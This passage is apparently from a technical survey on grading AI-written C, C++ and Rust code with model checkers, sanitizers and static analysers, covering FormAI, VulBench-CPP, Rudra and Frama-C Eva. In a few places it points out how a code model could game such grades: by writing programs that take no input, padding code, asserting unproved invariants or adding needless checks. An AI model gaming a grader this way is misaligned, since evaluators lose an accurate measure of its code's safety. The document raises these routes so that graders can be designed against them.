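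The overflow is undefined behaviour, but the `scanf` reports are doubtful. A call such as `scanf("%s", name)` copies a word of any length into a fixed-size array and can write past its end. The adding program instead uses `scanf("%d", &number1)`, which stores one integer in an integer variable and cannot write past it. A number too large for the variable does cause undefined behaviour, but that is a different fault. The published categories do not separate the two uses.

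This matters because unchecked input makes up so much of the total. In 2023, input functions of the `scanf` family accounted for 88,049 of 197,800 violations (45%), and arithmetic overflow for another 12%. In 2024, the `scanf` family accounted for 30% of 765,366 violations. The largest category that year, at 38%, was the use of a null pointer, which points to no object. The paper links this category to unchecked return values. A common example is a program that requests memory with `malloc` and doesn't test whether the request succeeded. That example would pass under the competition's rule that `malloc` always succeeds.

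These are shares of violations, and one program can contain many, so they do not show how many programs would pass without the `scanf` reports. Anyone could calculate that number from the public labels, which list every violation.

Calling all these programs "vulnerable" also overstates what ESBMC found, which is that some input breaks a generic property in its model of the program. That is a security hole only if an attacker can supply the input, and there is no attacker when someone runs a program to add two numbers on their own computer. Nobody specified which inputs the programs had to handle, so under FormAI they in effect had to handle every input. That standard suits a network service better than a classroom exercise.

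The 2023 paper states that it did not aim to measure correctness, and that correctness would be hard to verify for a request such as a board game "in an artistic style". The 2024 paper leaves for future work whether the programs that passed show better coding or merely avoid user input. If a developer used this grade to train a model, the model could easily raise its score by writing programs that take no input.

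### Differences between models

The 2024 paper gives these results for eight of the nine models:

| Model | Pass | Violation | Time-out | Violations per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 15.5% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 26.0 |
| Llama2-13B | 12.4% | 51.3% | 31.8% | 23.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 11.6% | 67.0% | 16.3% | 43.7 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 9.5% | 63.9% | 24.1% | 30.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4% | 62.1% | 25.9% | 25.4 |
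| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.3% | 65.1% | 26.1% | 29.5 |
| Falcon-180B | 6.5% | 62.1% | 28.7% | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.2% | 57.1% | 36.8% | 16.5 |

The models rank differently on different measures. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest pass rate but also the fewest violations per line. It wrote the longest programs, which gave it more chances to make a mistake and gave ESBMC more to analyse before the time limit. Gemma-7B has the third-highest pass rate and the highest violation rate, because ESBMC reached a verdict on more of its programs.

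The same calculation used for the whole collection puts the share of programs free of these errors at 4–43% for GPT-4o-mini, 15–47% for CodeLlama-13B and 12–33% for Gemma-7B. All eight models' ranges overlap, so the experiment does not show which model does best, and the authors also decline to say. They suggest that violations per line may be the fairest measure because it does not penalise long programs, but a model can lower that figure too by padding its code with harmless lines.

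The models differ more clearly in the kinds of error they make. `scanf` overflows make up 43% of GPT-4o-mini's violations and null-pointer errors make up 22%. For Llama2-13B, the shares are 9% and 54%. Two models with similar overall rates can therefore need quite different corrections.

### Missed bugs and false alarms

The claims about missed bugs changed between versions. The 2023 paper labelled passing programs only as "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k" and explained that a stronger label would require unlimited unwinding and time. An early version of the 2024 paper, which covered 265,000 programs, acknowledged that a pass at a bound of 1 could give "a false impression" when the error occurs later. It also said that a pass up to a bound ensures "the absence of false negatives" (missed bugs), which is true only of bugs within that bound. The abstract of the final version claims only that the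 method "reduces false negatives", which is easier to defend because ESBMC left more than a quarter of the programs undecided.

The authors also softened their claim about false alarms. In 2023 they argued that counterexamples rule out false alarms entirely, but in the final 2024 abstract they claimed only that counterexamples minimise them. Several of the same researchers later tested this directly. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 tools and models on 250 small C programs that security experts had written by hand, 150 of them with one planted flaw. ESBMC found 53 of the flaws and raised 32 false alarms, while CBMC found only 18 but raised none. Many of the missed flaws, such as hard-coded passwords, are outside the scope of any generic check, so the detection figures understate how well the tools do on memory errors. The 32 false alarms are harder to excuse,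 because the authors say that in theory a bounded model checker raises one only if it has a bug or reports a far-fetched scenario. They reported some of the 32 to ESBMC's developers as bugs.

The false-alarm rate on FormAI may be quite different, because the programs and settings were not the same. But bugs in ESBMC can produce wrong counterexamples, and the team reported 17 bugs in it during the 2024 work, including some in its overflow checks and its implementation of k-induction. Cordeiro, ESBMC's lead developer, is an author of both FormAI papers and of *CASTLE*, so the group knows the tool well but also has an interest in its reputation. A quick safeguard would be to compile each program with a sanitizer and run it on the input from the counterexample. If the sanitizer reports the same error, the violation is real.

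### After FormAI

The models used for FormAI are now far out of date, so its percentages are historical. More recently, in *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 500 security-related prompts to each of seven widely used models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left the most capable models of the time for later work. Their tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 responses, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. They describe 1,055 of the findings as formally proven with the Z3 solver.

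The similarity to FormAI's 62% is a coincidence, because the methods differ. The tool searches the code for suspicious patterns, then uses Z3 to check a single arithmetic condition out of context. A typical pattern is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which requests memory for `n` four-byte integers. Z3 searches for a 32-bit `n` that makes the product wrap around, and finds one such as 1,073,741,825. The product is then 4, so the program would allocate only four bytes for about a billion integers.

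This proves that the multiplication can wrap if `n` is unrestricted and the arithmetic uses 32 bits, but not that the program ever lets `n` get large enough to cause it. A bounded model checker would determine whether it does by including the rest of the program in the formula. On an ordinary 64-bit machine, the product has 64 bits, and no positive 32-bit `n` can make it wrap.

Blain and Noiseux tested seven findings by running them in small drivers and confirmed six. Four of these were memory errors that a sanitizer detected. The other two were a weak password hash and an SQL injection, which generic properties do not cover. Seven hand-picked cases are weak evidence about the other thousand findings, and the drivers supplied Z3's values directly, so they did not test whether a real caller could pass them.

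In the same study, six established analysis tools missed 88 of 90 Z3 findings from an earlier, smaller set of prompts. The authors, who founded the company behind the tool, take this as evidence of a gap in the other tools, but it could equally mean that many of the findings are not reachable errors. In another experiment, the models recognised 70 of 89 flagged programs as vulnerable when asked to review their own code. They were shown only flagged programs, so a model that calls all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

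Neither FormAI nor *Broken by Default* includes human-written code for the same tasks, so neither can show that AI-written code is worse. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) makes that comparison for C++, and the result depends on the tool. Sanitizers found more faults in the AI-written programs, but among the programs ESBMC could decide, it found violations more often in the human-written ones.

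## VulBench-CPP: static analysis, sanitizers and model checking on the same programs

VulBench-CPP, the benchmark used for the comparison in *The Illusion of Safety*, contains 8,918 C++ programs that people or language models wrote for 851 competitive-programming tasks. The researchers ran up to four graders on each program.

### The programs and the graders

The tasks come from CodeContests, a public collection of contest problems with test inputs and human solutions. The researchers took up to two human solutions per task and requested three from each of three open-weight models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B.

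- Functional tests run a program on the public inputs and check its output.
- Static analysis, here with the tools cppcheck and clang-tidy, looks for suspicious code without running it.
- Two sanitizers, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, watch for errors while the program runs on the same public inputs.
- ESBMC checks each program for up to 60 seconds, following each loop for at most ten iterations.

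The functional tests and sanitizers cover only 4,962 programs because 291 of the tasks had no public tests and some programs did not compile.

### How sanitizers detect an error

AddressSanitizer detects invalid memory accesses. It keeps a compact record, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may use. In the design Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues describe in *AddressSanitizer*, each shadow byte covers eight ordinary bytes. A value of 0 means all eight are usable, a value *k* from 1 to 7 means only the first *k* are, and a negative value means none are. The tool also puts unusable strips of memory, called red zones, around each array or other object, and the compiler inserts a check before each memory access.

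Take `char a[10]`, an array of ten one-byte elements that starts at an address divisible by eight. Its two shadow bytes are 0 and 2, and those of the red zone after it are negative. Before a one-byte access at address *A*, the program looks up the shadow byte for *A*. If the value is a positive *k*, the access is valid only if

(*A* mod 8) + 1 ≤ *k*.

For `a[9]` the left side is 2, so the access goes ahead. For `a[10]` it is 3, so the program reports an error and stops.

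AddressSanitizer marks freed memory as unusable and delays its reuse, so a later access through an old pointer normally triggers a report. The checks slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 73% on average, which is a small enough slowdown for routine testing.

AddressSanitizer can miss an access that jumps over the red zone. A write to element 500 of a 100-byte array may land inside another valid array, where the shadow memory marks the bytes as valid. The compiler inserts the checks after most optimisations, so if it has already reduced the faulty table search from the first section to `return true`, there is no out-of-bounds read left to check.

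UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer mainly covers errors other than memory errors. For signed addition, the compiler adds a check that the result fits its type. In an example from LLVM's documentation, *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, adding 1 to 2147483647 produces a run-time message that the sum "cannot be represented in type 'int'". By default the program then keeps running, so it can overflow and still pass its functional test.

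Neither tool should raise false alarms unless it has a bug itself, so the study can call a sanitizer report a confirmed violation.

### Where the inputs come from

A sanitizer detects an error only when an input triggers it. VulBench-CPP used only the contests' public tests, but a fuzzer can generate many more inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with sample inputs, changes them at random, and keeps any variant that reaches new code as a starting point for further changes.

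The documentation for one such tool, LLVM's *libFuzzer*, demonstrates this on a function that crashes only if its input begins with `HI!`. Three random bytes would match about once in 16.8 million attempts, but the fuzzer can find them one at a time. An input beginning with `H` reaches a new line of code, so the fuzzer keeps it and then looks for the `I`, followed by the `!`. In the published log, the last progress message before the crash is for attempt 1,832.

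Contest programs are harder to fuzz usefully. A typical input is a number *n* followed by exactly *n* values within stated limits, and random changes soon break those rules. Without a generator that follows them, the fuzzer would report crashes on inputs the program never had to handle.

### Miri

For Rust, Miri detects more kinds of undefined behaviour than sanitizers do. It interprets an intermediate form of the program instead of running machine code, which lets it track information that a normal execution discards. Jung, Kimock and colleagues (2026) explain in *Miri* that the tool records which memory the program has initialised and which allocation each pointer came from. Miri therefore reports an error when a pointer to one array is used to access another, even if the address is valid. AddressSanitizer can miss this error when the pointer lands far outside its original array.

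Miri's developers ran it on the tests of 59,136 Rust libraries. In 7.8% of the libraries, at least one test showed undefined behaviour, and 51.8% passed completely. Another 21.7% used operations Miri does not support, such as calls to C libraries, and a grader would have to treat these as inconclusive. On a small benchmark, Miri was 3,000 to 7,000 times slower than unoptimised native code, which is too slow for typical fuzzing.

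Miri still checks one execution at a time, so if two threads can interact in several ways, it may miss the faulty interaction. In one of the paper's examples, it finds the data race in about 90% of runs. Jung's *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation of testing tools and says that overcoming it generally requires model checking or deductive verification.

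### What a clean result covers

A clean sanitizer run covers only the executions that took place, while a completed model check covers every execution that the model of the program allows.

VulBench-CPP ran ESBMC with unwinding assertions off, however, so a pass means only that ESBMC found no violation within ten iterations. One Gemma program shows the consequence. It repeatedly subtracts the smallest prime divisor of *n* from *n*, and counts the steps:

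```cpp
long long n;
cin >> n;
int count = 0;
while (n != 0) {
    long long d = -1;
    for (long long i = 2; i * i <= n; ++i)
        if (n % i == 0) { d = i; break; }
    if (d == -1) d = n;
    n -= d;
    count++;
}
```

When *n* is even, the program subtracts 2 each time and needs *n*/2 steps. For an even *n* of about 4.3 billion or more, the step count overflows an `int`. Three of the eight public tests trigger this overflow, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reported it. ESBMC passed the program because the overflow occurs after more than two billion iterations.

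### Three comparisons between people and models

The odds ratios in the table compare the models' code with human code. Odds are the number of flagged programs divided by the number of unflagged ones, and a ratio above 1 means the tool flags the models' code more often.

| Grader | Models' programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 33–46%, depending on the model | 45% | 0.68 (0.57–0.81), cppcheck only |
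| Sanitizers, programs that ran a test | 15.5% | 4.3% | 2.15 (1.52–3.03) |
| ESBMC, programs it decided | 56.9% | 60.1% | 0.75 (0.61–0.92) |

The paper's headline sanitizer rates are lower, at 9.3% for the models and 2.6% for people, because their denominators include programs that compiled but had no tests to run, which a sanitizer could not have flagged. With or without those programs, the models' rate is 3.6 times the human rate.

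Similar rates under static analysis are weak evidence about safety, because most cppcheck findings concern code quality, such as a variable that is set but never used. Longer programs receive many more warnings, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the models' code had fewer than human code. Cppcheck also reported possible buffer errors in 5.2% of the human programs and almost none of the models'.

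The sanitizer comparison needs statistical care because up to nine model-written programs address the same task. If a task involves sums too large for an `int`, several of them may overflow for the same reason, and they should not count as independent evidence. The researchers used generalised estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for correlation between solutions to one task. For the sanitizers the final equation was

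log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × (written by a model) + β₂ × (test pass rate),

where *p* is the probability of a violation. The odds ratio for model authorship is e^β₁, or 2.15. Applied to the human rate of 4.3%, it gives about 9%, so "roughly twice as likely" is a fair summary.

Contrary to the abstract, this result does not control for code length. Length and the number of tests were candidates for the equation, but the selection procedure dropped them because neither had a significant effect. The researchers also repeated the regression 200 times, each time with only two randomly chosen model-written programs per task. The median odds ratio was 2.55, and the result was statistically significant every time.

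It is less clear whether to adjust for the pass rate. An overflow can cause a wrong answer, so adjusting for wrong answers can remove part of the effect under study. Without any adjustment, the odds ratio is about 4. The adjusted figure of 2.15 compares the risk in a model's program with the risk in a human program that passes as many tests. The unadjusted difference is more relevant to someone deciding whether to run the code as delivered.

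The models' programs and the human ones also differ in the kinds of error they contain. Sanitizers found signed overflow in 5.05% of the models' compiled programs and 0.66% of the human ones. They found writes or reads past the end of a heap buffer (memory requested at run time) in 2.39% of the models' programs and 0.24% of the human ones. One category of out-of-bounds read was more common in human code, at 1.20% compared with 0.78%.

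### Why ESBMC and the sanitizers disagree

Among the programs that ran a test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. One reason is that ESBMC considers every possible input, while the contest rules exclude most of them. Of the 2,058 violations it reported across the whole benchmark, 1,261 were arithmetic overflows, often on values that the rules don't allow in tests.

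The paper's own example of an error that only ESBMC caught is a Gemma program containing these lines:

```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i) cin >> x[i];
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d) { /* ... */ }
```

ESBMC reports that `n - 1` overflows if `n` is −2,147,483,648, the smallest `int`. The contest problem excludes this value, and a real execution would end before the subtraction because the third line would try to create a vector of negative length. C++ converts that length to a huge positive number, so the standard library throws an exception that ends the program. ESBMC's report is therefore a false alarm, most likely because its simplified model of `vector` lacks the length check.

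Adding the contest's limits to each check as assumptions would remove many such reports. However, someone would have to extract those limits, which are part of each program's functional specification, from 851 problem statements. A generic check on unrestricted inputs avoids that work.

ESBMC also left most programs undecided. It gave a definite verdict on 39.9% of them, ran out of time on 3,036 programs, and could not parse 26.0%. C++ programs rely heavily on a large standard library, and a model checker needs its own simplified models of it. ESBMC's *CPP Support* lists repairing these models as work in progress. ESBMC decided only 21.7% of the original programs, so the researchers made three kinds of edit to the source code to reach 39.9%.

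These gaps explain most of the sanitizer findings that ESBMC missed. Of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers flagged, ESBMC timed out on 290, could not parse 145, and returned an error on 3. It passed the remaining 99.

The tools disagree even on programs where ESBMC reached a verdict. ESBMC flagged 120 (55%) of the 219 such programs with a confirmed sanitizer violation, and 60% of the other 1,943. In this experiment, programs that ESBMC flagged were no more likely to have a sanitizer violation on the public tests than those it did not flag.

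The undecided programs also undermine the comparison between human-written and model-written programs. ESBMC decided 58.9% of the human programs but about a third of those from Gemma and Qwen. The table applies the interval method from the competition section to the programs that ran a test.

| Author | Violation | Pass | Undecided | Possible violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 877 | 634 | 2,456 | 22–84% |
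| People | 403 | 248 | 344 | 41–75% |

The human range lies within the models' range, so these results could not show which group writes safer code even if every ESBMC verdict were right. The researchers also treat the comparison as purely descriptive. But the comparison does weaken one reading of FormAI, because a high ESBMC violation rate is evidently not unique to AI-written code.

More computing time might help ESBMC, but a deeper search alone did not. In an additional run with 20 iterations and a 120-second limit, it reached a verdict on fewer programs and found 832 violations instead of 1,103. Repeating a run with the same settings changed the outcome for 537 programs (coincidentally the same number as above), because time-outs depend on how busy the machine is.

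Different tools' findings also overlap little outside contest code. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) tested 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on more than 100 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The fuzzers and the analysers found almost entirely different bugs, and most of the bugs escaped every tool. Combining methods can therefore help. On the small test programs in *CASTLE*, Dubniczky and colleagues got their best two-tool score by pairing ESBMC with CodeQL, a static analyser.

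### Correct programs and clean programs

VulBench-CPP includes functional tests, so it can show how often a program that passes a safety check also passes those tests. The counts below follow from the paper's figures for the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test.

| Outcome | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests, no sanitizer violation | 750 | 721 |
| Passed all tests, violation | 14 | 27 |
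| Failed a test, no violation | 2,603 | 231 |
| Failed a test, violation | 600 | 16 |

Of the 3,353 model-written programs with a clean sanitizer run, only 750, or 22%, passed all their tests. A grader that used sanitizers alone would have accepted the other 2,603, which gave a wrong answer or failed in some other way. Of the human-written programs with a clean run, 76% passed all their tests, so a clean run is much better evidence that a program works when a person wrote it. This is because people submitted far more correct solutions to begin with, not because the sanitizer was more accurate on their code.

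Of the models' programs with a violation, 98% also failed a test. If a grader already requires programs to pass every test, adding sanitizers would remove only 14 of the 764 remaining model-written programs and 27 of the 748 human ones. The human rate is twice as high, the reverse of the overall result. The paper attributes this to selection, since only 19% of the models' programs passed every test, against 75% of the human ones, and the models' passing programs may come mainly from easier tasks.

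Removing even 1.8% of the programs is worthwhile, because those programs have undefined behaviour on inputs they must handle, and a different compiler could turn their right answers into wrong ones. The sanitizers ran on the same inputs that the programs had just passed. Running them on additional valid inputs would probably find more errors, and would not require knowing the correct outputs.

### Contest code and older models

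The programs are short and algorithmic, and they read well-formed input from a trusted source. Software that runs for months, shares memory between threads or handles network traffic can fail in ways that such tasks seldom test.

The three models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the rates should not be applied to today's systems. The researchers make no claim about frontier models. The models also wrote each program in a single attempt from one prompt, whereas coding agents can now compile, test and repair their work. An agent that runs its own tests with sanitizers enabled could remove many of these violations before anyone grades the code.

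For each model tested, the share of compiled programs with a sanitizer violation varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across three sets of solutions. When the prompt included two clean human solutions to other problems, the violation rate on a sample of tasks fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, but the new programs had only 20 violations, so the difference could easily be chance.

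## Frama-C and Rudra: false alarms as errors in the grade

ESBMC and the sanitizers missed errors in VulBench-CPP because they examined only some executions. A sound analyser reports every violation of the properties it checks, within its model of the language. But it also raises false alarms, and a grader that counts them as defects marks correct code as wrong.

### Value ranges and lost relations

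Eva, the abstract-interpretation tool in Frama-C, is a sound analyser. For each variable at each point in the code, it computes a set that contains every value the variable could have there in any execution, and possibly some it never has. *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026), the tool's manual, explains that by default Eva lists up to eight integers individually and stores larger sets as ranges, such as 0 to 255.

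Eva calculates with these sets. If `x` is between 0 and 10, then `x + 1` is between 1 and 11. Where two program paths join, Eva merges their sets. It raises an alarm whenever it cannot exclude a bad value, for example when the set for a divisor contains 0.

This function returns the last element of a chosen part of an array:

```c
int a[10];

int last(int recent) {
    int start, len;
    if (recent) { start = 8; len = 2; }     // the last two elements
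    else        { start = 0; len = 10; }    // the whole array
    return a[start + len - 1];
}
```

The index is 9 on both paths, so the access is always valid. With default settings, Eva computes the following sets:

| Point in the program | `start` | `len` | `start + len - 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the `if` branch | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| End of the `else` branch | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| After the branches join | 0 or 8 | 2 or 10 | 1, 9 or 17 |

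After the join, Eva has one set of values for each variable and no record of which `start` belongs with which `len`, so it must allow for a `start` of 8 with a `len` of 10. That combination gives an index of 17, and Eva flags the access.

Loops cause a similar loss. Eva normally merges the passes through a loop and widens the ranges until they stop growing. In one of the manual's examples, a loop of 100 passes sometimes sets `y` to twice the loop counter. The exact result is an even number from 0 to 200, but Eva reports an even number from 0 to 256. If the program then used `y` as an index into an array of 201 elements, Eva would raise a false alarm.

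Whether a program can make an invalid access is undecidable in general, so every tool must, on some programs, fail to finish, miss a violation or flag correct code. Eva is designed to finish on every program and report every violation, so it must flag some correct programs.

### Removing an alarm

More analysis time can still remove a particular false alarm. The annotation `//@ split \cases;` before the `if` in `last` makes Eva analyse the two branches separately until the function ends. Eva then finds an index of 9 in each case and raises no alarm. Splitting on the value of `start` after the branches merge would be too late, because Eva would still combine each value of `start` with both lengths.

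Another remedy is to record relations between variables. Eva's optional octagon domain stores constraints of the form

*l* ≤ ±*X* ± *Y* ≤ *u*

for pairs of variables that occur in the same instruction. In `last`, the two variables never do. If the programmer sets only `start` in the branches and then writes `len = 10 - start`, the octagon domain can record that they add up to 10, which is enough to prove the access valid.

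These remedies make the analysis slower or more precise, but they cannot hide an error. Assertions and loop invariants need more care, because Eva can use an invariant to narrow a range even if it cannot prove the invariant. The alarm then disappears and an unproved claim takes its place. A grader should count unproved claims as alarms, since otherwise a model could remove an alarm by asserting that the error is impossible. Frama-C's other plug-ins may be able to prove such claims. *CASP* (2025) describes two of these plug-ins. RTE inserts checks for run-time errors, and WP uses SMT solvers to try to prove those checks and any written specification.

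### Rudra

Rudra looks for memory-safety errors in `unsafe` Rust code by searching for risky patterns. This method is not sound, but it is fast enough to scan a whole public library collection. *Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (Akilesh, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rudra's original developers ran it on more than 43,000 packages and found 264 previously unknown bugs.

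One pattern is an operation that bypasses Rust's ownership rules, followed by a call to a function that the caller supplies:

```rust
fn update<T>(slot: &mut T, f: impl FnOnce(T) -> T) {
    unsafe {
        let old = std::ptr::read(slot);   // two copies of one value
        let new = f(old);                 // what if f panics?
        std::ptr::write(slot, new);
    }
}
```

Suppose the value is a string. If `f` panics, Rust frees the string's memory through `old` during cleanup. The original owner later frees that memory again, which is a memory-safety violation. A programmer can prevent this by adding a guard that ends the process if `f` panics. The code is then safe, but a search for the pattern alone would still flag it.

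Rudra can also miss errors, and its official test suite includes a known example. A clean result from Rudra is therefore much weaker evidence than one from Eva.

### 4,879 warnings and a learned filter

Akilesh and colleagues updated Rudra for current versions of Rust and ran it on about 20,000 crates (Rust packages) that contained `unsafe` code. It produced 4,879 warnings. One reviewer classified all of them by hand and judged 1,247 to be real errors and 3,632 (74.4%) to be false alarms. A second reviewer independently classified 150 of the warnings and agreed with the first on 82.7% of them, so a fair number of the labels are open to dispute.

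The researchers then trained a neural network to separate the two groups. It used about 87 features of each warning, such as the complexity of the types involved and the number of downloads of the crate. When these were not enough, it could trigger a short fuzzing run, which it did for about 23% of warnings. Training added 15 points for a correct classification and subtracted 15 for a wrong one, so hiding a real bug was penalised no more than keeping a false alarm, although hiding a bug is usually much worse for a safety check.

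On 732 warnings held back for testing, the filter kept 74.6% of the real errors, and 59.0% of the warnings it kept were real. The paper compares this precision with 25.6% for unfiltered warnings and concludes that the filter more than doubled it.

That comparison appears to be wrong, because the filter's published accuracy, precision and detection rate are consistent only if about 45% of the test warnings were real, not 25.6%. On those warnings, the filter raised precision from about 45% to 59% and, by the same figures, kept 42.5% of the false alarms. For a batch with the same mix as the full collection, it would keep about 930 of the 1,247 real errors and 1,540 of the 3,632 false alarms, so only about 38% of the remaining warnings would be real.

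A filter can be safer if a sound analyser makes the final decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. A language model wrote a small harness around the code, and the system dropped a warning only if Eva could rule out the error there. With four models, it removed 49–64% of the false alarms and none of the bugs. When GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to drop without Eva, accuracy was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher, but it dropped 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. Accuracy is a poor measure here because false alarms outnumber bugs four to one.

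The method is not itself sound, because the language model may write a driver that omits the inputs that cause the error. The system checks for common mistakes of this kind but cannot rule them all out. It lost none of 40 bugs, which is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%.

### What false alarms do to a score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are defective, and an analyser flags all 100 along with 20% of the 900 clean ones. It flags 280 programs, of which only 36% are defective. A grader that trusts the flags reports a pass rate of 72% when the true rate is 90%. In general, if a share *d* of programs is defective and the analyser flags all of them plus a share *f* of the clean ones, the share of flagged programs that are truly defective is

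*d* / (*d* + *f*(1 − *d*)).

As models write better code, a smaller share of the flagged programs are defective, so a count of flags increasingly measures the analyser's false alarms. If only 10 programs in 1,000 are defective, the same analyser flags 208, and fewer than 5% of those are defective.

A constant false-alarm rate would at least leave the ranking of models intact. But the rate depends on how a program is written, as the two ways of setting `len` show, and models differ in style. The table compares three hypothetical models that each write 1,000 programs:

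| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective programs | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Clean programs flagged | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Total flagged | 145 | 280 | 240 |
| Reported pass rate | 85.5% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| True pass rate | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Models A and B write equally safe code but score 13.5 points apart. Model C's code has half as many defects as model A's, but model C ranks lower. SV-COMP can deduct points for false alarms because it has an answer key, which a grader of new code lacks.

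A practical correction is to check a random sample of each model's flagged programs by hand. If 36 of 100 sampled programs from model B have real defects, the estimate for all 280 flagged programs is 36%, or about 101, with a margin of roughly 20 either way. This is enough if the analyser is sound, but an unsound analyser can miss defects, so someone also has to check a sample of the programs that passed.

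### Studies that checked the warnings by hand

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) show how much this can matter. They ran three static analysers on patches for more than 20,000 GitHub issues in Python projects, comparing Llama 3.3's patches with the developers' own. The tools raised 1,440 alerts on the model's patches and 1,398 on the developers'. The researchers then kept only alerts in files where at least two tools had found a new problem, and one of the team inspected each remaining alert. This left 135 confirmed vulnerabilities in the model's patches and 12 in the developers'.

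The paper's per-tool counts do not match those raw totals. They add up to 1,768 alerts for the model and 1,105 for the developers. Even that ratio of 1.6 is far below the eleven-fold difference after inspection. Nobody inspected the alerts that only one tool raised, so the true vulnerability counts may be higher.

The share that survived inspection also varied among the coding agents, which the researchers tested on a smaller set of 2,294 issues:

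| Source of patches | Alerts inspected | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, all issues | 185 | 135 | 73% |
| Developers, all issues | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| OpenHands | 195 | 44 | 23% |
| SWE-agent | 54 | 4 | 7% |

Many of the rejected OpenHands alerts concerned files the agent had left behind, such as scripts for reproducing a bug. Without the inspection, OpenHands would appear to have introduced 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities as SWE-agent, but the confirmed ratio is 11. Most findings in this study are weaknesses such as command injection, which generic properties do not cover, but unchecked alerts affect a ranking in the same way.

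In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) checked C code with Infer, an analyser from Meta that is not sound. Infer raised 44 warnings on 356 short programs by four older models. The researchers each checked every warning independently and found five false alarms, a much lower share than for Rudra. Removing these still changed which model had the fewest warnings. Gemma 7B originally had the fewest, with 7 to Llama 3 8B's 8, but three of Llama's were false, so Llama had the fewest after the correction, with 5.

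Infer gave no warnings for 328 of the 356 programs. Only 201 of the 356 passed all their functional tests, so at least 127 of the programs without warnings failed at least one test.

Other researchers have also avoided relying on the tool alone. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) graded code with the analyser CodeQL, but the researchers also inspected every snippet for false alarms and missed weaknesses. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared two analysers' reports with 1,080 hand-labelled samples. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave a model an analyser's alerts while it wrote code. Grading that code with the same analyser would have been circular, and the study measured security by separate means, including tests and live exploits.

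Hand checks can be wrong too. Li and colleagues describe a kernel bug that both a reviewer and an earlier language-model filter had dismissed. The code checks that a value is at most 16, then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. But the check applies to a 64-bit number, which the program then truncates to 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check and becomes 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

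### The case for a sound analyser

Someone deciding whether to accept a program, rather than ranking models, may prefer a tool that raises false alarms to one that misses errors. If Eva finishes without an alarm, the program has none of the run-time errors Eva checks for on any input the analysis covers.

The manual demonstrates this on Skein, a cryptographic hash function. A small test program compiled, ran and printed eight plausible numbers. Eva raised an alarm because the program had tried to request an 8-byte hash by passing 8 to a function that expects the length in bits. Only the first of the eight numbers was part of a hash, and the other seven came from uninitialised memory. After the length was corrected, Eva analysed the program for every possible 80-character message instead of one fixed message, which is more inputs than testing could cover, and raised no alarms.

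The result applies to one sequence of calls. Like any generic check, it does not show that the hash is correct. Eva also does not prove termination.

For a lack of alarms to count, the analysis must also have finished and covered the right code. If the user starts the analysis at the wrong function, Eva may treat faulty code as unreachable and skip it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026), Eva succeeded on only 145 of 355 C files. The summary table lists the other 210 with zero alarms, which lowers the average from 0.29 alarms per file to 0.12. A grader that used only the alarm count would give those 210 files full marks.

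There is also an argument for changing the code into code that the analyser can handle. The manual describes a program that initialises five variables by moving a pointer from the first to the last, assuming they are adjacent in memory. Eva cannot analyse this, but it can analyse a version that assigns each variable by name. The second version is also better code, because C does not guarantee the order of variables in memory. A coding agent could make such changes whenever Eva raises an alarm, so that a false alarm would take some computing time to resolve instead of causing a failed grade.

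Eva works best on embedded software. Its results are often imprecise for programs that use linked lists or other dynamically allocated data, so rewarding code for raising no alarms would favour fixed-size arrays even where a list is the better choice.

A model can also remove an alarm with an unnecessary check. In `last`, adding `if (start + len > 10) return 0;` would rule out an index of 17 if the analysis were precise enough to use the check. The check does no harm while the function is correct, but if someone later sets the wrong length, the function will return 0 instead of reading outside the array, and Eva will not flag the wrong answer.

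## Proof harnesses for CBMC and Kani: assumptions that make a check pass

CBMC and Kani can check one function without the rest of its program, but someone has to specify which inputs the function may receive. They do this by writing a proof harness, a small driver that creates arbitrary inputs, restricts them with assumptions, and calls the function. If the assumptions exclude the inputs that cause an error, the tool reports success on faulty code.

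### A harness line by line

This C function, adapted from an example in *AutoSOUP*, clears a list of one-byte records:

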